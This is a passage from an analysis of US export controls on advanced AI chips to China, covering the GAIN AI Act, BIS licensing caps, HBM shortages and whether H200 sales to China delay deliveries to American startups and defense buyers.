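That undermines Lutnick's idea of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American chips, because a government trying to end that dependence will not let its companies buy enough to sustain it. But the American offer was also poor. It was an older chip with a 25% tariff, from a country that had banned and then unbanned the H20 within three months. A supporter of the dependence argument could say that nobody tried it properly, and that steady access to better chips from 2022 onward would have given Beijing less reason to worry and left Huawei with fewer customers.

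The events of 2026 can't settle that. Washington loosened its policy in January and tightened it again in November, while Beijing was restricting imports for its own reasons, so nobody can attribute Huawei's growth to either government alone. A chip also takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to finished module, so most of what Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 began production in 2025, before the H200 rule existed, and many of those chips contained HBM that had been stored since 2024.

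It isn't clear how dependent China remains on Nvidia. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped there in the first half of 2026, or 34% of the market, though almost no H200s arrived in that period. IDC did not identify the products or say whether they included Blackwells, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). They might be H20s, weaker cards or chips that came through unofficial channels. Xu said that Huawei had probably overtaken Nvidia, based on Huawei's own figures, but he admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to count.

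Events in 2026 undermined the claim that Nvidia needs Chinese revenue to design its next chips. The company forecast $108 billion in total revenue for its third quarter without counting any data-center sales in China. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there, which would be about 2% of the forecast.

People who argue about whether export controls help Huawei often combine two policies with different effects. Refusing to sell finished chips gives Chinese companies a reason to build their own, while refusing to sell lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory makes it hard for them to do so. A government could sell H200s and keep the restrictions on machines, as the Trump administration roughly did for most of 2026. If the restrictions on machines and memory failed, refusing to sell chips would be much more likely to backfire, because Huawei could supply them instead.

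### The GAIN AI Act

Warren was also concerned about who gets the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia. The GAIN AI Act, which she sponsors with Jim Banks, would require chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before they sell them to China or other countries of concern.

Under the bill, a company would get a license to export chips to China only if it certified that American customers had been free to buy them first, that it had no backlog of American orders, and that it was not giving the foreign buyer better terms. In effect, an American startup would have a right of first refusal over a shipment bound for Alibaba.

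The Senate passed the measure on 9 October 2025 as part of its defense bill, according to the Senate Banking Committee, and Warren and Banks introduced it separately in November. Microsoft publicly supported it, and Amazon reportedly did too. Both companies buy large numbers of Nvidia chips, so their support suggests that supply was tight, though they may also have wanted foreign competitors to wait for them. Nvidia opposed the bill, saying it would solve a problem that didn't exist because the company never deprived American customers of chips to serve others.

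Congressional leaders left the measure out of the final defense bill that December, and it has not become law. But much of it survived in the BIS rule of January 2026, as conditions protecting American buyers. The rule has no right of first refusal, and a later administration could repeal it without Congress. Congress turned to Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act. Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to soften the act or remove it from the 2027 defense bill, according to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*.

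The Institute for Progress estimated in March that the rule's 50% cap on exports would let AMD export about 29,600 of its MI325X chips. By May, BIS had approved at least 150,000 for subsidiaries of Tencent and ByteDance. AMD may have sold far more of these chips in the United States than outsiders think, or the licenses may allow shipments only up to the cap. If neither is true, BIS approved about five times as many chips as its rule permits.

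### Whether sales to China delay American orders

Nvidia has said that licensed H200 sales to China will not affect its ability to supply American customers. This is plausible for chips that were already in a warehouse, but much less plausible for chips that TSMC had yet to make.

Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, according to the Institute for Progress. Most American buyers had moved on to Blackwells. Sales of the H100 and H200 together fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Selling this stock to China would hurt an American customer only if that customer wanted an H200 at the price Nvidia was offering China.

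Nvidia reportedly offered the chips to Chinese buyers for about $27,000 each, while online prices in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000. Large American companies negotiate discounts, so they may already have been able to buy the chips for less, but a university paying the list price could reasonably complain.

The average price of renting an H200 also rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later, so people still wanted to use the chips even if few companies wanted to buy them. Sales to China can't have caused that increase, because they hadn't begun.

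Making new H200s for China uses memory that could go into faster chips for American customers. In early 2026 TSMC made about 250,000 more H200s for Nvidia to sell to China. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM and a B200 uses eight of the same kind, so the memory in 100,000 H200s could have gone into 75,000 B200s. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, so American customers would lose about 1.7 units of compute for every unit China gained.

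The Institute for Progress presents this as a maximum. It assumes that memory suppliers can't increase production at all and that every B200 would have gone to an American customer. The first assumption is nearly true for 2026. All three major suppliers of HBM had sold out for the year, and Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory. TSMC was also short of advanced wafers and of capacity for the packaging step that joins processor and memory. The second assumption slightly overstates how many chips American buyers would have received, since they have about 75% of the world's AI compute.

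Nvidia's behavior is the best evidence of a trade-off between supplying China and supplying other customers. In early March, while it waited for Beijing to allow imports, it reportedly moved capacity from the H200 to its new Vera Rubin chips, which American customers wanted. Later that month Huang said Nvidia was restarting H200 production for China. He also said that Nvidia was going to be short of chips. If it is, making hundreds of thousands of extra chips for China will probably make other customers wait longer.

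The wait would probably be short, though. On the maximum estimate, the 250,000 new H200s displace about 190,000 B200s, or 430,000 H200 equivalents. That is just under 2% of the compute Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. If Nvidia spread the loss evenly, its customers would wait about a week longer. If TSMC had made all of the roughly 880,000 approved chips from scratch as H200s, the delay would have been a little over three weeks. Only the largest plausible volume of sales would cause a delay in the range of "weeks or months" that Warren asked Rudd about.

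Nvidia would not spread the loss evenly. A cloud company with a contract for 100,000 chips has lawyers and can threaten to buy from Google or AMD, while a startup that wants 50 has neither advantage. So a small average delay could still mean a long wait for the startups and universities that Warren and Kim wrote about. Checking this would require delivery dates by type of customer, which nobody has published.

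### Military suppliers

Rudd told Warren that he was not aware of chipmakers putting China ahead of American buyers, and there is still no publicly documented case of a Pentagon supplier receiving chips late because of sales to China. Such a case would have been surprising, because Nvidia delivered few chips to China in 2026 and already had many in stock. The most likely cause of any delay is the 250,000 H200s that Nvidia built for China, which would have delayed Blackwell orders that could have been any customer's.

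Unlike startups, the Pentagon can also give an order a priority rating under the Defense Production Act, which requires an American supplier to fill it before ordinary commercial orders. The rating passes down to subcontractors, so it can cover a drone maker's order for Nvidia chips. The rating has no legal force over TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but Nvidia decides which customers get the chips they make for it. The military buys far fewer chips than Microsoft or Google, so Nvidia could serve it first without any other large customer noticing.

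National laboratories and small defense startups are more exposed to a shortage. They may not have a rated order, and many rent their compute from cloud companies, so they would face higher prices or full data centers and have no way to connect either to China.

BIS could find out more than any of them. The Institute for Progress drew up questions for BIS to ask before approving an export, including how long American customers were waiting, what prices they had been quoted, and what TSMC would make without the Chinese order. Nvidia could answer the first two from its order book, but BIS would have to ask TSMC about the third.
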